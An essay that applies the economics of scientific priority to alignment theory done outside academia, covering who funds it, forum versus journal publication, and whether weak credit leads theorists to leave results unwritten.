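# Credit for being first in open science, and what its absence does to alignment theory outside academia

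## Where alignment theory is done and how its authors are paid and published

Open science is the practice of publishing research so that anyone can check and use it. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued that it rests on the priority rule, the custom of crediting a discovery to whoever makes it public first. Their argument starts from the difficulty of paying for knowledge. A published theorem is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Its author can't easily charge for it, and so needs some other reason to disclose it in enough detail for others to check and use.

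Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, does not fit this account easily. Much of its theory comes from people who work at nonprofits or live on grants and who post their results on online forums, where journals, citations and tenure (a permanent university post) matter little. If Dasgupta and David are right, the lack of academic credit should have visible effects. Theorists might keep results to themselves, leave errors uncorrected, or fail to build on each other's work. How large these effects could be depends on how many theorists work without academic credit, and the common view that the field lies outside the universities is only partly right.

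### What alignment theory is

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, rather than experiments on particular models. One example is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against those probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

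Another is infra-Bayesianism. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Kosoy, 2020) starts from the fact that an AI acting in the real world can never have a complete and correct hypothesis about it, because the world contains the AI itself and may contain things that are even more complex. The theory replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian reasoning with a set of distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over that set.

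Both belong to agent foundations, the study of what an agent is and how it should reason and make decisions. Other alignment theory is closer to established disciplines such as learning theory, game theory and complexity theory.

### Who does it and who pays

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has the most detailed head count. It sorts the field into research agendas and estimates the full-time staff on most of them, including eight theory agendas.

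| Agenda | What its researchers are after | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents, including infra-Bayesianism | 3 |
| Heuristic explanations | Explanations of neural networks good enough to predict rare, extreme behaviour | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety procedure works in the limit of enough data and training | 5–10 |
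| Natural abstractions | How minds form concepts, and when one mind's concepts translate into another's | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | How an agent can modify itself and keep its goals | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Formal conditions under which powerful agents seek power or accept shutdown | 1–10 |
| Other corrigibility | Obstacles to building AI that accepts correction | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | Ways to infer an AI's goals whatever hardware or architecture it runs on | 1–10 |

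These estimates add up to between 14 and 73 people, but even that range is rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and gave no figure for agent foundations in general, and some people, such as John Wentworth, are listed under two headings. The order of magnitude is probably right, though, and it is small. The same review's estimate for the routine work of adjusting models after their initial training, which most of the large companies do, is more than 500 people.

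New funding could change this. In 2026 Geoffrey Irving, until then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), launched a nonprofit, now named Resolution, with colleagues from the institute and from Timaeus, a small research group that applies a branch of pure mathematics to neural networks. At its launch, Resolution wrote that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory, and it aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, then awarded it more money than theorists in this field had ever had to spend. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the work needs. Part of the money will go to experiments and computing, and part to salaries, which Resolution promises will be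 well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer.

Other nonprofits are much smaller. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on heuristic explanations. Its founder, Paul Christiano, came back to run it in 2026 and wrote in *Returning to ARC* that it would probably grow rapidly over the following months. Vanessa Kosoy's group, CORAL, pursues the learning-theoretic agenda. ALTER (2026) reported that CORAL's grants from British government bodies and Open Philanthropy run to about the end of 2027. Kosoy is paid through ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit that works mainly on AI policy. MIRI, where much of this theory began, has turned mainly to policy and public communication.

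Other authors have little or no research organisation around them, and live on grants or write in their spare time. Arb Research's lists of recent work in agent foundations and natural abstractions mix papers with forum posts, some under pseudonyms. What a few funders ask for matters a great deal to such authors, and theory is a minor part of it. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025), the guide to a large call for proposals, covers 21 areas. Only a handful are theoretical or conceptual, including the theoretical study of what neural networks tend to learn.

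Universities do a larger share of alignment theory than a reader of the forums would think. When UK AISI opened a fund for alignment research in 2025, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, far more institutions than there are dedicated alignment groups. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total fund at £27 million. Professors lead two of the three projects it gives as examples. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training predictable. Not all of the 60 projects are theory, though.

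The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue for the field, recruited editors in 2026 who are another rough sample of alignment theorists. At least four of its eight senior editors hold university posts, at MIT, Stanford, Toronto and University College London. The board also includes Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured position in mathematics at Melbourne to work at Timaeus. Journals look for editors with academic standing, so the share of academics among theorists is likely lower.

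Companies also do some theory. In 2025, Irving and Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind published a new protocol for debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a weaker judge can find the truth. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, divides his time between OpenAI's safety team and a chair at Toronto. But Resolution's founders, including Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, think safety research at the AI companies has narrowed to a few bets, most of them purely empirical. They compete with those companies for recruits, so they have a reason to say this, but Arb Research's lists of company output also suggest it.

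There seems to be no proper count of alignment theorists by employer, but the evidence here suggests that universities do a good deal of the theory within existing disciplines, such as game theory, economics or learning theory. Work on agent foundations and related areas, where the questions come from alignment itself, happens mostly at nonprofits and on forums. The absence of academic credit is mainly an issue for this second kind of work. Even then, theorists at nonprofits can publish academically. ARC, for example, has had papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and at ITCS, a conference in theoretical computer science.

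### From idea to reader at a university

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and three colleagues wrote a short mathematical paper on when a machine that is unsure of its user's wishes has reason to let the user turn it off. They called it the off-switch game. They first released it as a preprint, a paper that its authors make public before peer review, usually on the server arXiv. Peer review is the stage at which an editor or a conference committee sends the paper to other experts, usually anonymous, who judge whether it is sound and worth publishing. An international AI conference accepted the off-switch game in 2017. (In computer science the leading conferences carry about as much weight as journals.)

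After that, other researchers could cite the paper or ignore it. Committees that decide on jobs, grants and tenure look at citation counts, the names of the venues, and letters from senior people in the discipline. Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor at MIT with his own research group. This paper alone doesn't explain his career, but his official biographies still mention it, and Arb Research's list for 2025 has two new papers on the problem by other people.

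At a university, an author gives away a result and gets credit that strangers can read off a CV. The author can then exchange that credit for a salary and time to do more work, without anyone involved having to care about alignment in particular.

### From idea to reader on the forum

The forum route consists of two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is an open discussion site about reasoning, with much material on AI. The Alignment Forum shares LessWrong's software and database but restricts who may post. It opened in October 2018 as the successor to a smaller site for agent foundations, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry.

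Full members can post directly to the Alignment Forum and promote other people's LessWrong posts to it. The AI Alignment Forum's 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put their number at only 50 to 100. A job in alignment was not enough to become one, because several existing members first had to be excited about the newcomer's work. Everyone else's posts go into a queue. Under the rules in the AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, moderators decide within three days and explain any refusal in at least a sentence. The post appears on LessWrong while they decide, and regardless of the outcome, so membership affects standing more than access to readers. The restriction has still caused some resentment. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher who had co-written a set of summaries of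 70 recent papers complained of being refused after a long and opaque process.

Readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is called karma. An author's karma is the sum over everything he or she has written. LessWrong asks people to vote up what they want to see more of, and gives more weight to votes from users with more karma. Alignment Forum members' votes also feed a separate score, which LessWrong displays beside the general one, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. The forum's founders described this voting as a distributed rating of quality and added the words "peer review", in quotation marks. The voting resembles peer review in that the members who vote are often experts, but nobody assigns them a paper, and they need not read to the end or give a reason.

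Infra-Bayesianism took this route. According to Filan's (2021) podcast introduction, Kosoy had worked in software engineering for more than 15 years and had written only three papers, even after several years in alignment. Her early ideas were scattered over a number of posts. Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, tried to gather them into one short post, found that the mathematics did not quite work, and spent five months developing a replacement with her. A few acquaintances commented on drafts before the posts went up in August 2020, with an invitation to join a group reading on a chat server and perhaps to collaborate. Private drafts of this kind are common in the field, and some never go further. Arb Research excluded such drafts, which it calls "gdoc samizdat", from its review.

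Responses came over years and included explanations by other people, a critical review, and a $500 prize for restating the theory in the language of game theory. By then Kosoy was living on support from MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, according to the notice for a LessWrong listening party, *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Larger grants followed that included money to hire, and in 2022 her group advertised on the forum for a mathematician. Appel and Kosoy published a formal paper on the same line of work in 2025, five years after the posts. The original posts now open with a note that sends beginners elsewhere because the notation is out of date.

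Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Jess Riedel, who organise a conference for mathematical alignment research, compared journals and forums at their best in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025). They wrote that a good journal finds the right expert and gets them to read carefully a manuscript that others might have skimmed or missed. A good forum publishes the result almost at once, draws comments within hours or days from whoever is interested, and lets the author correct the text afterwards. They also think that academic journals are still not a good place to publish abstract, long-term alignment work, so many people who do this work cannot freely choose between the two.

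A citation shows that another researcher used a result or wanted to mention it, whereas karma shows that readers liked a post. Hard mathematics has few readers. The two posts from August 2020 that contain most of the groundwork for infra-Bayesianism have 41 and 22 points, while a "very non-technical" explanation from 2023 has 70 and the critical review has 109. Growth in the site's audience may explain some of the gap. Still, a funder who relied on karma alone would have ranked the theory below the commentary on it, and a tenure committee would have had no use for karma scores.

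## Why credit for being first leads scientists to publish

A tenure committee that counts papers and citations is mostly counting credit for being first. Scientists have long cared about this credit. Newton and Leibniz fought over who had invented calculus, and many lesser figures have spent years on similar quarrels. In his 1957 essay *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, the American sociologist Robert Merton concluded that these quarrels came more from the institution of science than from the temperament of scientists. He thought vanity was not enough to explain them, because some of the scientists involved were modest in everything else, and bystanders with nothing to gain often joined in. Scientists are expected to make original contributions, and recognition from other scientists is the main proof that they have done so.

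Merton thought science would suffer if the wrong people often got credit for discoveries, even though he granted that a discovery is worth just as much when this happens. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, object that he left it unclear how science would suffer. They argue that credit is a large part of scientists' reward, so if it regularly went to the wrong people, scientists would have less reason to do the work and to publish it.

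This answer comes from two earlier papers by Partha Dasgupta and Paul David. *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, which circulated from 1985 and appeared as a book chapter in 1987, looks for an economic difference between science and technology. Dasgupta and David settled on disclosure, since scientists hurry to make their findings public and technologists don't. They were not satisfied with the usual criteria, such as how abstract or practical the research is. *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994) builds this distinction into the general framework that they thought economists lacked. The 1996 paper, which Dasgupta wrote with three other economists, restates the argument of both.

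Dasgupta and David's definition of science does not depend on who pays for the research. A military laboratory that keeps its findings secret counts as technology even though the public funds it, and an alignment theorist who lives on a private grant and posts every result on a forum is doing science. But such a theorist may not get credit for being first, which in their account is the reward that leads scientists to publish.

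### Paying for research and paying for disclosure

Because a published theorem is a public good, each user can wait for somebody else to pay for it, however large the total benefit. Selling a theorem privately is also difficult, because a buyer wants to know what they are buying, and a seller who explains the theorem has already given it away. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. He thought it was greatest in basic research, where many uses are in fields the seller knows nothing about.

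All this applies only once the theorem is public. Until then, its author can keep it secret, and nobody else can use it. Barba Navaretti and colleagues argue that knowledge becomes a public good only when somebody discloses it and claims no exclusive rights, because people can otherwise use secrecy and patents to exclude others from it. Anyone who funds open research therefore has to pay for both the work and its disclosure, since a researcher could do the work without disclosing it.

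Barba Navaretti and colleagues describe three ways for a society to pay for research. The government can do the research itself and publish what it finds. It can grant patents and copyrights, so that authors can charge for use of their work. Or it can subsidise researchers on condition that nobody owns the results, which is roughly how universities operate. If everyone could observe what researchers do, and contracts could cover every eventuality, all three would work equally well. The funder would specify how much careful work it wanted and what should happen to the results, and pay for exactly that.

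### Why the reward goes to the winner

No funder can write such a contract, because funders can't see how hard or how well a researcher works. This is called the monitoring problem. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, grants that a university can check whether people turn up at the laboratory, give lectures and supervise students, but it can't check how well they think. Results are an imperfect guide too, because they depend heavily on luck, and after a bad year the funder can't tell whether the researcher was idle or unlucky. But outsiders can at least inspect results. If funders paid for effort or good intentions, anyone could claim to have worked hard and nobody could refute it. Barba Navaretti and colleagues suggest that this is one reason a scientist who fails at a very hard problem gets sympathy but not admiration.

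Funders who pay for results still have to decide what to give the people who finish second. In Dasgupta and David's account, these people get very little, partly because a paper that repeats exactly what an earlier one reported adds little. David contrasts this with mining, where the second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first. It is also hard to verify who came second. A tennis tournament can pay the losing finalist because everyone saw the match, but in research a rival can copy the winner's published result and claim to have found it independently, so nobody can say for certain how far behind the others were.

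Neither reason holds completely. David accepts that a repeated finding helps to show whether the original was reliable. In theoretical work, where a faulty proof can look right for a long time, an independent second proof might be quite valuable. Scientists also often know who was close. The biologist Peter Medawar wrote that if James Watson and Francis Crick had not found the structure of DNA, Linus Pauling would almost certainly have found it soon. Today a dated preprint or forum post can show that the runner-up had most of a proof before the winner announced it, which makes false claims easier to expose. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, describe winner-takes-all as an idealisation and hold only that inferior results earn disproportionately little. Economists have since measured the gap between first and second place.

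The reward for being first encourages scientists to disclose their work as well as to do it. Scientists cannot prove that they were first without showing what they found, and other scientists will not accept a claim they cannot check. In return for publishing, the scientist who was first gets what Medawar called "moral possession" of the discovery. Legal possession is usually impossible, and nobody involved wants it. Barba Navaretti and colleagues call this a remarkable social innovation, because scientists acquire a kind of private property by giving up exclusive use of their knowledge.

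Disclosure brings a result to people with the skill or equipment to use it, which its discoverers may lack. It also lets other scientists look for errors, so those who build on the result can take more risks elsewhere in their own work. David adds that because a scientist's peers decide how significant a finding is, scientists have reason to work on questions whose answers will help those peers.

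### Why winners also need a salary

A scientist whose income depended only on being first would be taking a large gamble. Someone might work on a proof for five years, finish a week late, and earn nothing. Most people dislike risks this large, and those without private means can hardly take them. Barba Navaretti and colleagues conclude that scientists could not solve this by borrowing, because lenders can't see how hard they work. A scientist with a loan might slack, lose the race and default. A flat fee for everyone who enters the race would remove most of the risk, but people would collect it whether or not they found anything interesting.

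In the economic theory of contracts, the best contract is roughly one close to a fixed fee if a project is very risky or the person doing it is very averse to risk. Otherwise, it is better to let that person keep almost all the value of what they produce. Barba Navaretti and colleagues think that contracts in science are more like the first kind and contracts in technology more like the second. A fixed fee alone would give scientists too little reason to work hard, so on top of a fixed salary they can earn promotion, research money, prizes and the esteem of colleagues by getting results and getting them first.

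Universities pay scientists the fixed part of their income for teaching. Arrow called it "something of a lucky accident" that teaching and research go so well together. A university can pay for a lecture because it can check that the lecture took place, and the same salary supports the lecturer through years when the research fails.

Alignment theorists on grants or nonprofit salaries receive the fixed part of the pay without having to teach. The funder gets only research in return, and may be unable to judge its quality. Renewing the grant can serve as the bonus for a good result, but only if the funder can recognise one. For university research, people throughout the discipline help judge the results, and most of them have no money at stake.

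### Why rivals share anything before they publish

Priority rewards people for publishing finished work, but it also gives them a reason to hide unfinished work. Suppose two mathematicians are trying to prove the same theorem, and each has proved a lemma, a minor result, that the other needs. Sharing a lemma makes it more likely that the other will finish first. Both would be better off if both shared, but each does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and if the two never deal with each other again, both will keep quiet out of self-interest.

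Two researchers who wouldn't help each other in a single encounter may do so if they expect to meet again. Suppose getting help gains each of them *b*, and giving it loses them *c*, a smaller amount. Two people who always help each other gain *b* − *c* every time. Someone who takes help and gives none gains *b* once, then nothing if the other refuses to help again. Helping is at least as good a policy as long as the probability of another round is at least *c*/*b*. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, the two can keep sharing as long as there is always at least a 40% chance that they will deal with each other again. People who are about to retire or change fields have less to lose by keeping their lemmas to themselves. Other colleagues may also refuse to help someone if they hear that the person never gives anything back.

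According to AcaWiki's summary of the 1994 paper *Toward a new economics of science*, Dasgupta and David thought repeated dealings and strong norms prevented many of the inefficiencies that the priority rule would otherwise cause. Under these norms, which Merton described, scientists should treat knowledge as common property, judge claims regardless of who makes them, put the inquiry above personal interest, contribute something original and be sceptical. David admits that even scientists who profess these norms don't always follow them. Barba Navaretti and colleagues say that universities pass the norms on during a scientist's training, along with a love of the scientific life and some disdain for money.

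Alignment theory is a small field, so the same people are likely to deal with each other many times, which should favour sharing. Short grants discourage sharing, because a theorist who may have to leave the field next year has less use for a colleague's future help.

### What the race costs

The economists who defended the priority rule acknowledged that, even when repeated dealings encourage sharing, scientists are reluctant to release partial results for fear that a rival will use them to reach the more important one. Merely hearing that something is possible can greatly help competitors. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain invented the first working transistor at Bell Laboratories in December 1947. According to a history that Barba Navaretti and colleagues quote, perhaps 25 organisations could by then have made one if they had known that it could be done. The two inventors had an interest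 in publishing quickly to establish their priority, but Bell needed time to prepare its patents and kept the discovery secret for some seven months. Scientists who want priority have the same reason as Bell to keep quiet when they have half a proof and believe the other half is within reach.

Duplicated work is another drawback of competing to be first. Merton collected cases in which several people had made the same discovery independently, and called them "multiples". Dasgupta and Maskin point out that such cases probably understate the duplication, because historians seldom record the teams that tried the same thing and failed. Some duplication is useful. When nobody knows which approach will work, it makes sense to have several teams on one problem, and sometimes more than one will succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin asked whether competition produces more duplication than is useful.

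In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two research teams each choose a project from the same range and get results of quality *x*₁ and *x*₂. Only the better result is useful to the rest of the world, so the social benefit is max{*x*₁, *x*₂}. The team with the better result receives all of this benefit, and the other team receives nothing. They assume that funders can monitor effort perfectly, to isolate the effect of winner-takes-all pay. They then compare the projects the teams would choose with those that would be best for society.

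The two differ because the winner's reward is larger than the winner's contribution. The social benefit can be rewritten as

max{*x*₁, *x*₂} = *x*₂ + max{*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0}.

Without the first team, the world would still have had *x*₂. The first team therefore adds only *x*₁ − *x*₂, but when it wins it collects all of *x*₁. This gives each team too strong a reason to improve its chance of winning, and Dasgupta and Maskin prove that both will spend too much on doing so.

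Under somewhat stronger assumptions, teams also take too many risks. In one of their examples, the second team's result will have a quality between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. The first team can choose a project with the same range, or a riskier one that ranges from 3 to 6 and has the same average. Their numbers imply that the riskier project raises the first team's expected reward by about 0.28, but raises the expected quality of the better result by only about 0.22. The difference comes out of the second team's expected reward. If the riskier project cost an extra 0.25, the first team would still choose it, even though the extra cost would exceed the expected gain in quality.

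Dasgupta and Maskin, who had no settled view beforehand, found that rival projects would be too similar. When a team moves to an unusual approach, its rival becomes more likely to succeed in the cases where the team fails. This is good for the world, but the team isn't rewarded for it. Suppose two teams can follow a popular approach that has a 40% chance of working. If they both do, they succeed or fail together, and each is first half the time, so each has a 20% chance of the prize. If one team switches to an unrelated approach with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one team succeeds rises from 40% to 52%. But the switching team's chance of the prize falls to 16%, even if it is first half the time when both succeed, so it stays with the popular approach.

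Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". Their model is mainly about competing firms, and how well it applies to academics depends on how closely scientific credit resembles a prize that only the winner gets. A larger reward for second place would reduce the distortion. They could not say whether competition leads to too much research overall, because some of the effects they found work in opposite directions. They also left out the possibility that people who are afraid of being scooped (beaten to publication by another team with the same result) will publish before checking their work properly.

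Dasgupta and David concluded in their 1994 paper that the rules of open science cannot distribute research effort in the best possible way, but that they serve the long-run growth of knowledge well within whatever budget society allows (Chinese translation, *通向新科学经济学*, 达斯古普塔 and 戴维, 2021). They thought that some parts of the system were crude, and that it might be more fragile than people imagined if funding fell. They were thinking of cuts to public science and did not consider a field that had grown up largely outside public science.

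### An invented example

In this made-up example, a theorist has proved something useful but has not written it up. Being first is worth 100 to the theorist and being second is worth 20, counting everything that credit brings, from the respect of colleagues to a better job. Writing the result up properly takes time and trouble that the theorist counts as a loss of 30. A rival working on the same problem has a 10% chance of finishing within a month. The result is worth 500 to society.

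| Situation | Calculation | Payoff to the author |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit, publish now | 100 − 30 | 70 |
| Full credit, publish in a month | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 − 30 | 62 |
| Credit cut to 25, publish now | 25 − 30 | −5 |
| Credit cut to 25, author values the social benefit at 2% | 25 + 0.02 × 500 − 30 | 5 |

With full credit, the author publishes immediately. Waiting reduces the author's expected credit by 8, which is the 10% risk of being scooped multiplied by the priority premium of 80, the extra credit that the first team gets over the second. An author with more serious rivals would have more reason to hurry. If the rival had a 50% chance of finishing within the month, waiting would reduce expected credit by 40.

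When the credit for being first falls to 25, the author is better off leaving the result in a notebook. Society then loses a result worth 500 because publishing it would have left the author 5 worse off. Nobody else can easily fix this, because a funder willing to pay the 5 does not know that the result exists.

The last row describes an author who also cares a little about other people. Valuing the benefit to society at 2% of its worth adds 10 to the payoff, which is enough for the author to publish. At 1%, the author would be indifferent between publishing and not publishing. Making the write-up easier would also work. If it subtracted 20 from the payoff instead of 30, an entirely selfish author would gain 5 by publishing, even with the reduced credit.

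### What to expect where credit is weak

The theory's main prediction is that researchers in a field with weak credit will leave many useful results unpublished, or publish them in too little detail for others to check. This should happen mostly to work that takes a long time to write up and that few people will notice, such as a long technical proof. A short post about an idea takes little effort, so researchers may write one even for weak credit.

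Publication should also be slower. If credit for second place in the example fell in proportion, from 20 to 5, the premium would be only 20, and the author would lose 2 instead of 8 by delaying a month. Authors would have less reason to choose problems that matter to their peers, because their peers' approval would bring them less. This could make their work harder to build on.

Weak credit would also have some good effects. When researchers have little credit to win, they have little reason to hide partial results, crowd into the same approach or put great effort into beating each other. They should therefore share more unfinished work and pursue more varied projects than researchers in an academic discipline, even though they finish and publish less. Dasgupta and David's theory predicts a forum full of early ideas, so finding one would not refute it. A better test is whether authors do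 the laborious last stage of turning an idea into a result that strangers can check.

These predictions assume that researchers decide whether to publish mainly by what they themselves will gain. David counts reputation and the esteem of colleagues among those gains, and a theorist can earn both on a forum, so someone who gets little academic credit may still be rewarded for publishing. Someone who never wanted a university job might value the respect of 50 well-informed readers more than a line on a CV, although a bank or a new employer may not.

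Concern for others is a more serious challenge to the assumption. Barba Navaretti and colleagues knew that scientists have motives other than personal gain, but they still attributed the publication of findings to the priority rule. In the invented example, an author who gave the social benefit a weight of just over 1% would publish without any further reward. People who work on alignment because they think AI could cause a catastrophe may well give the social benefit much more weight.

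Such authors would still have less reason to hurry. Suppose they can drop the write-up if the rival publishes first. A selfish author with full credit would still publish at once, because waiting would be worth 0.9 × 70, or 63, against 70. For the author who gets reduced credit but values the social benefit at 2%, waiting is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10, or 5.5, against 5 for publishing now. If the rival does publish, this author has the satisfaction of seeing the result in use without having to write it up. The advantage is small, and it would disappear if the month's delay reduced the benefit to society by more than 25. But someone who wants a result to be public, and does not mind who publishes it, can reasonably wait to see whether somebody else will. If several authors reason this way about the same result, it may not appear for a long time.

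## The case that missing academic credit holds alignment theory back

The economic theory predicts that people who get little credit for writing up their research will often not bother. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described such people in a 2023 LessWrong post, a short, stylised account of a few conversations in which he had urged AI safety researchers outside academia to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025), a critical article about the field's isolation, repeats the three reasons they gave him: everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

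Krueger answered the first two reasons. He argued that strangers might have valuable expertise, that machine-learning researchers were taking safety more seriously as AI improved, and that anyone who couldn't write a paper could learn or hire someone to help. When the researchers said instead that they lacked time or motivation, he concluded that they had an incentive problem. He suggested that funders make their grants conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that strangers can find, read and judge.

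This would put people on grants under some of the academic pressure to "publish or perish". In the invented example, the theorist left a result unwritten because the write-up would take effort valued at 30 and earn credit valued at only 25. A funder could make the write-up worthwhile by making slightly more than 5 of the next grant depend on it. The funder would not have to know about the result beforehand, because the condition would apply to whatever the theorist found. But it would also apply to theorists who had found nothing worth writing up, and they might write weak papers to keep their grants.

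One commenter on Krueger's post objected that thousands of people already have funding that depends on legible outputs, and asked what another dozen would add. Another replied that nobody funds those thousands to produce the right kind of output. That reply works only if theorists can produce legible outputs without changing their subject. They may not be able to do so at machine-learning conferences, because MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) say in *an alignment journal coming soon* that foundational work that improves no benchmark has poor prospects there.

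Krueger's evidence is his recollection of a few conversations, and he was talking about everyone in AI safety outside universities and the large AI companies, including experimenters. Jacob Hilton, who ran ARC at the time, described another motive to Transformer. Someone who expects AI to reach human level within two years may feel there is no time for writing. More academic credit would do little to change that person's mind, because its benefits come over a career.

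### Whether not publishing protects the author

Krueger also offered an explanation he called cynical, which is that not publishing creates a moat around an author's research. Anyone who wants to work in the area has to come and talk to the author, who can act as a gatekeeper. The author also need not worry that someone with more skill and experience will show that the work is wrong or make it obsolete. Krueger said he was not accusing anyone of bad motives, and he later added that people could create a moat without trying to. He thought more competition would push them to write for academics, or at least more clearly.

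The argument fits Dasgupta and David's account well. The only person who understands a theory is hard to replace, and funders and newcomers have to ask that person about it. An author who publishes the theory gives up that position, and gets almost nothing in return where publishing earns little credit.

A commenter replied that nobody has to talk to the author, because anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum and read the research for free. The commenter thought any moat was around journals, which often charge for access and favour a more cryptic style. This is a good answer when the work is in a readable post, but a weaker one for drafts that circulate privately and posts that outsiders can't follow without help. Even then, the author may not want to keep outsiders out. Infra-Bayesianism is hard to follow, but its authors invited readers to study it with them.

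Another objection in the comments was that posting only on LessWrong makes it easier for others to steal an idea. Academics tend to credit whoever writes the paper, so the forum author gets fewer citations and less recognition. If that is right, a forum post doesn't secure priority among the people whose recognition could lead to a university job. This gives an ambitious theorist a reason either to write a paper quickly or to say nothing until one is ready.

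The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought that the researchers meant what they said. Either papers were not worth their time, or they exaggerated the burden because academic writing and publishing are boring and frustrating. He found both explanations much more plausible than a moat, but he agreed with Krueger that more of them should publish. In an exchange that the Alignment Forum preserves in *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and that they were now out of time.

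It is hard to tell whether a researcher skipped writing a paper out of boredom or self-protection, but an offer of help might show which. One commenter wondered whether somebody could make a full-time job of turning the best forum posts into papers. A bored or busy author should welcome that person, whereas an author protecting a position would find reasons to refuse. Krueger described no particular researcher who had held work back to keep rivals out, so the moat remains a conjecture about incentives.

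### Writing up as a public good

David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, made the argument closest to the economists' own. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who mostly publishes online, had told Krueger that some people may be right to think a conference paper is not worth the time it takes. Manheim replied that this was the wrong calculation. "Publication is a public good", he wrote, and most of the benefit goes to people other than the author. Many write-ups that would be well worth the time for the field are therefore not worth it for the author. Authors who consider only their own time and benefit all err towards writing up too little, so their mistakes don't cancel out.

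Suppose a paper takes 100 hours to write and saves each reader 5 hours of puzzling over a rough post. The author gets feedback and reputation worth 40 hours, and so loses 60 by writing it. The field gains overall if the paper has more than 12 readers. With 60 readers, it saves them 300 hours and leaves the field 240 hours better off, but an author who counts only personal gains still won't write it. With 8 readers, it saves them only 40 hours, less than the author loses, so the author is right to leave the post as it is.

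These figures are made up, but they show how much depends on the number of readers. Someone who says everyone worth talking to is already a colleague is assuming that number is very low. Krueger's point about strangers with useful expertise is that authors can't easily count readers they have never met.

Manheim's argument is weaker if authors already care about the benefit to others. He asked Kokotajlo for whom publishing was supposedly not worth the trouble. Kokotajlo answered that the researchers had the world or humanity in mind, though some were perhaps more focused on themselves. But even authors with humanity in mind can underestimate how many people would use a clear paper, and Manheim thinks publishing is worth the trouble far more often than people do it.

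A further difficulty is that research is also a public good. The 100 hours could go into another theorem, which would also mostly benefit other people. To show that theorists write up too little, one has to show that they undervalue writing more than they undervalue further research. Manheim gives a reason to think they do. Theorists can easily tell themselves that they are making "actual progress" when a referee would quickly find that the work repeats something they hadn't heard of, or is not fully thought through. In that case the next 100 hours of research are worth less than the theorist believes, and writing up the last result properly is one way to find that out.

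When Manheim and Issa Rice turned a forum post into a paper, Manheim found the additional writing, figures and citations valuable, but thought that switching to a more scholarly style and struggling with page margins added nothing of substance. Rice logged the hours they spent on the conversion, which is one of the few things anyone has measured in this debate. Manheim recommends that people start with preprints, which bring much of the benefit of a paper without the effort of peer review, although they get less feedback. He also worries that people who never publish a paper don't learn how, and then can't move to academic outlets when they want to.

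Manheim thinks people write substandard posts even for readers inside the field, and that if they aimed for more clarity, an academic version would take much less extra work. Much of what he wants, then, has little to do with universities. Better credit on the forum for careful exposition might achieve some of it without any journal.

### What academics complain about

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, who want to connect the Alignment Forum with academia, list complaints that some academics make about alignment work. Most of these complaints concern disclosure, quality or the accumulation of knowledge, each of which is a step in the economic argument for credit.

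| Complaint | Step in the argument | How academic credit should help |
|---|---|---|
| The work is sloppy or unsophisticated | Disclosure and quality | Authors get credit only for claims that other experts can check and accept |
| Authors reinvent what is already known | Accumulation | A repeated result earns little, so authors have reason to search for earlier versions |
| Authors neglect the academic literature | Accumulation | Earlier researchers want credit for their work and object when others leave it out |
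| Authors don't engage with the strongest criticism | Quality | Editors and referees can hold up a paper until its author responds |

The list also includes hubris and disregard for valuable academic norms, which are too general to match any one step. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel see substantial truth in many of the complaints but think critics often aim them at the wrong targets. They also report complaints about academics, such as their reluctance to criticise misleading work in public. All of this is testimony, so we can't tell from it how common the faults are or whether they are less common in academic papers.

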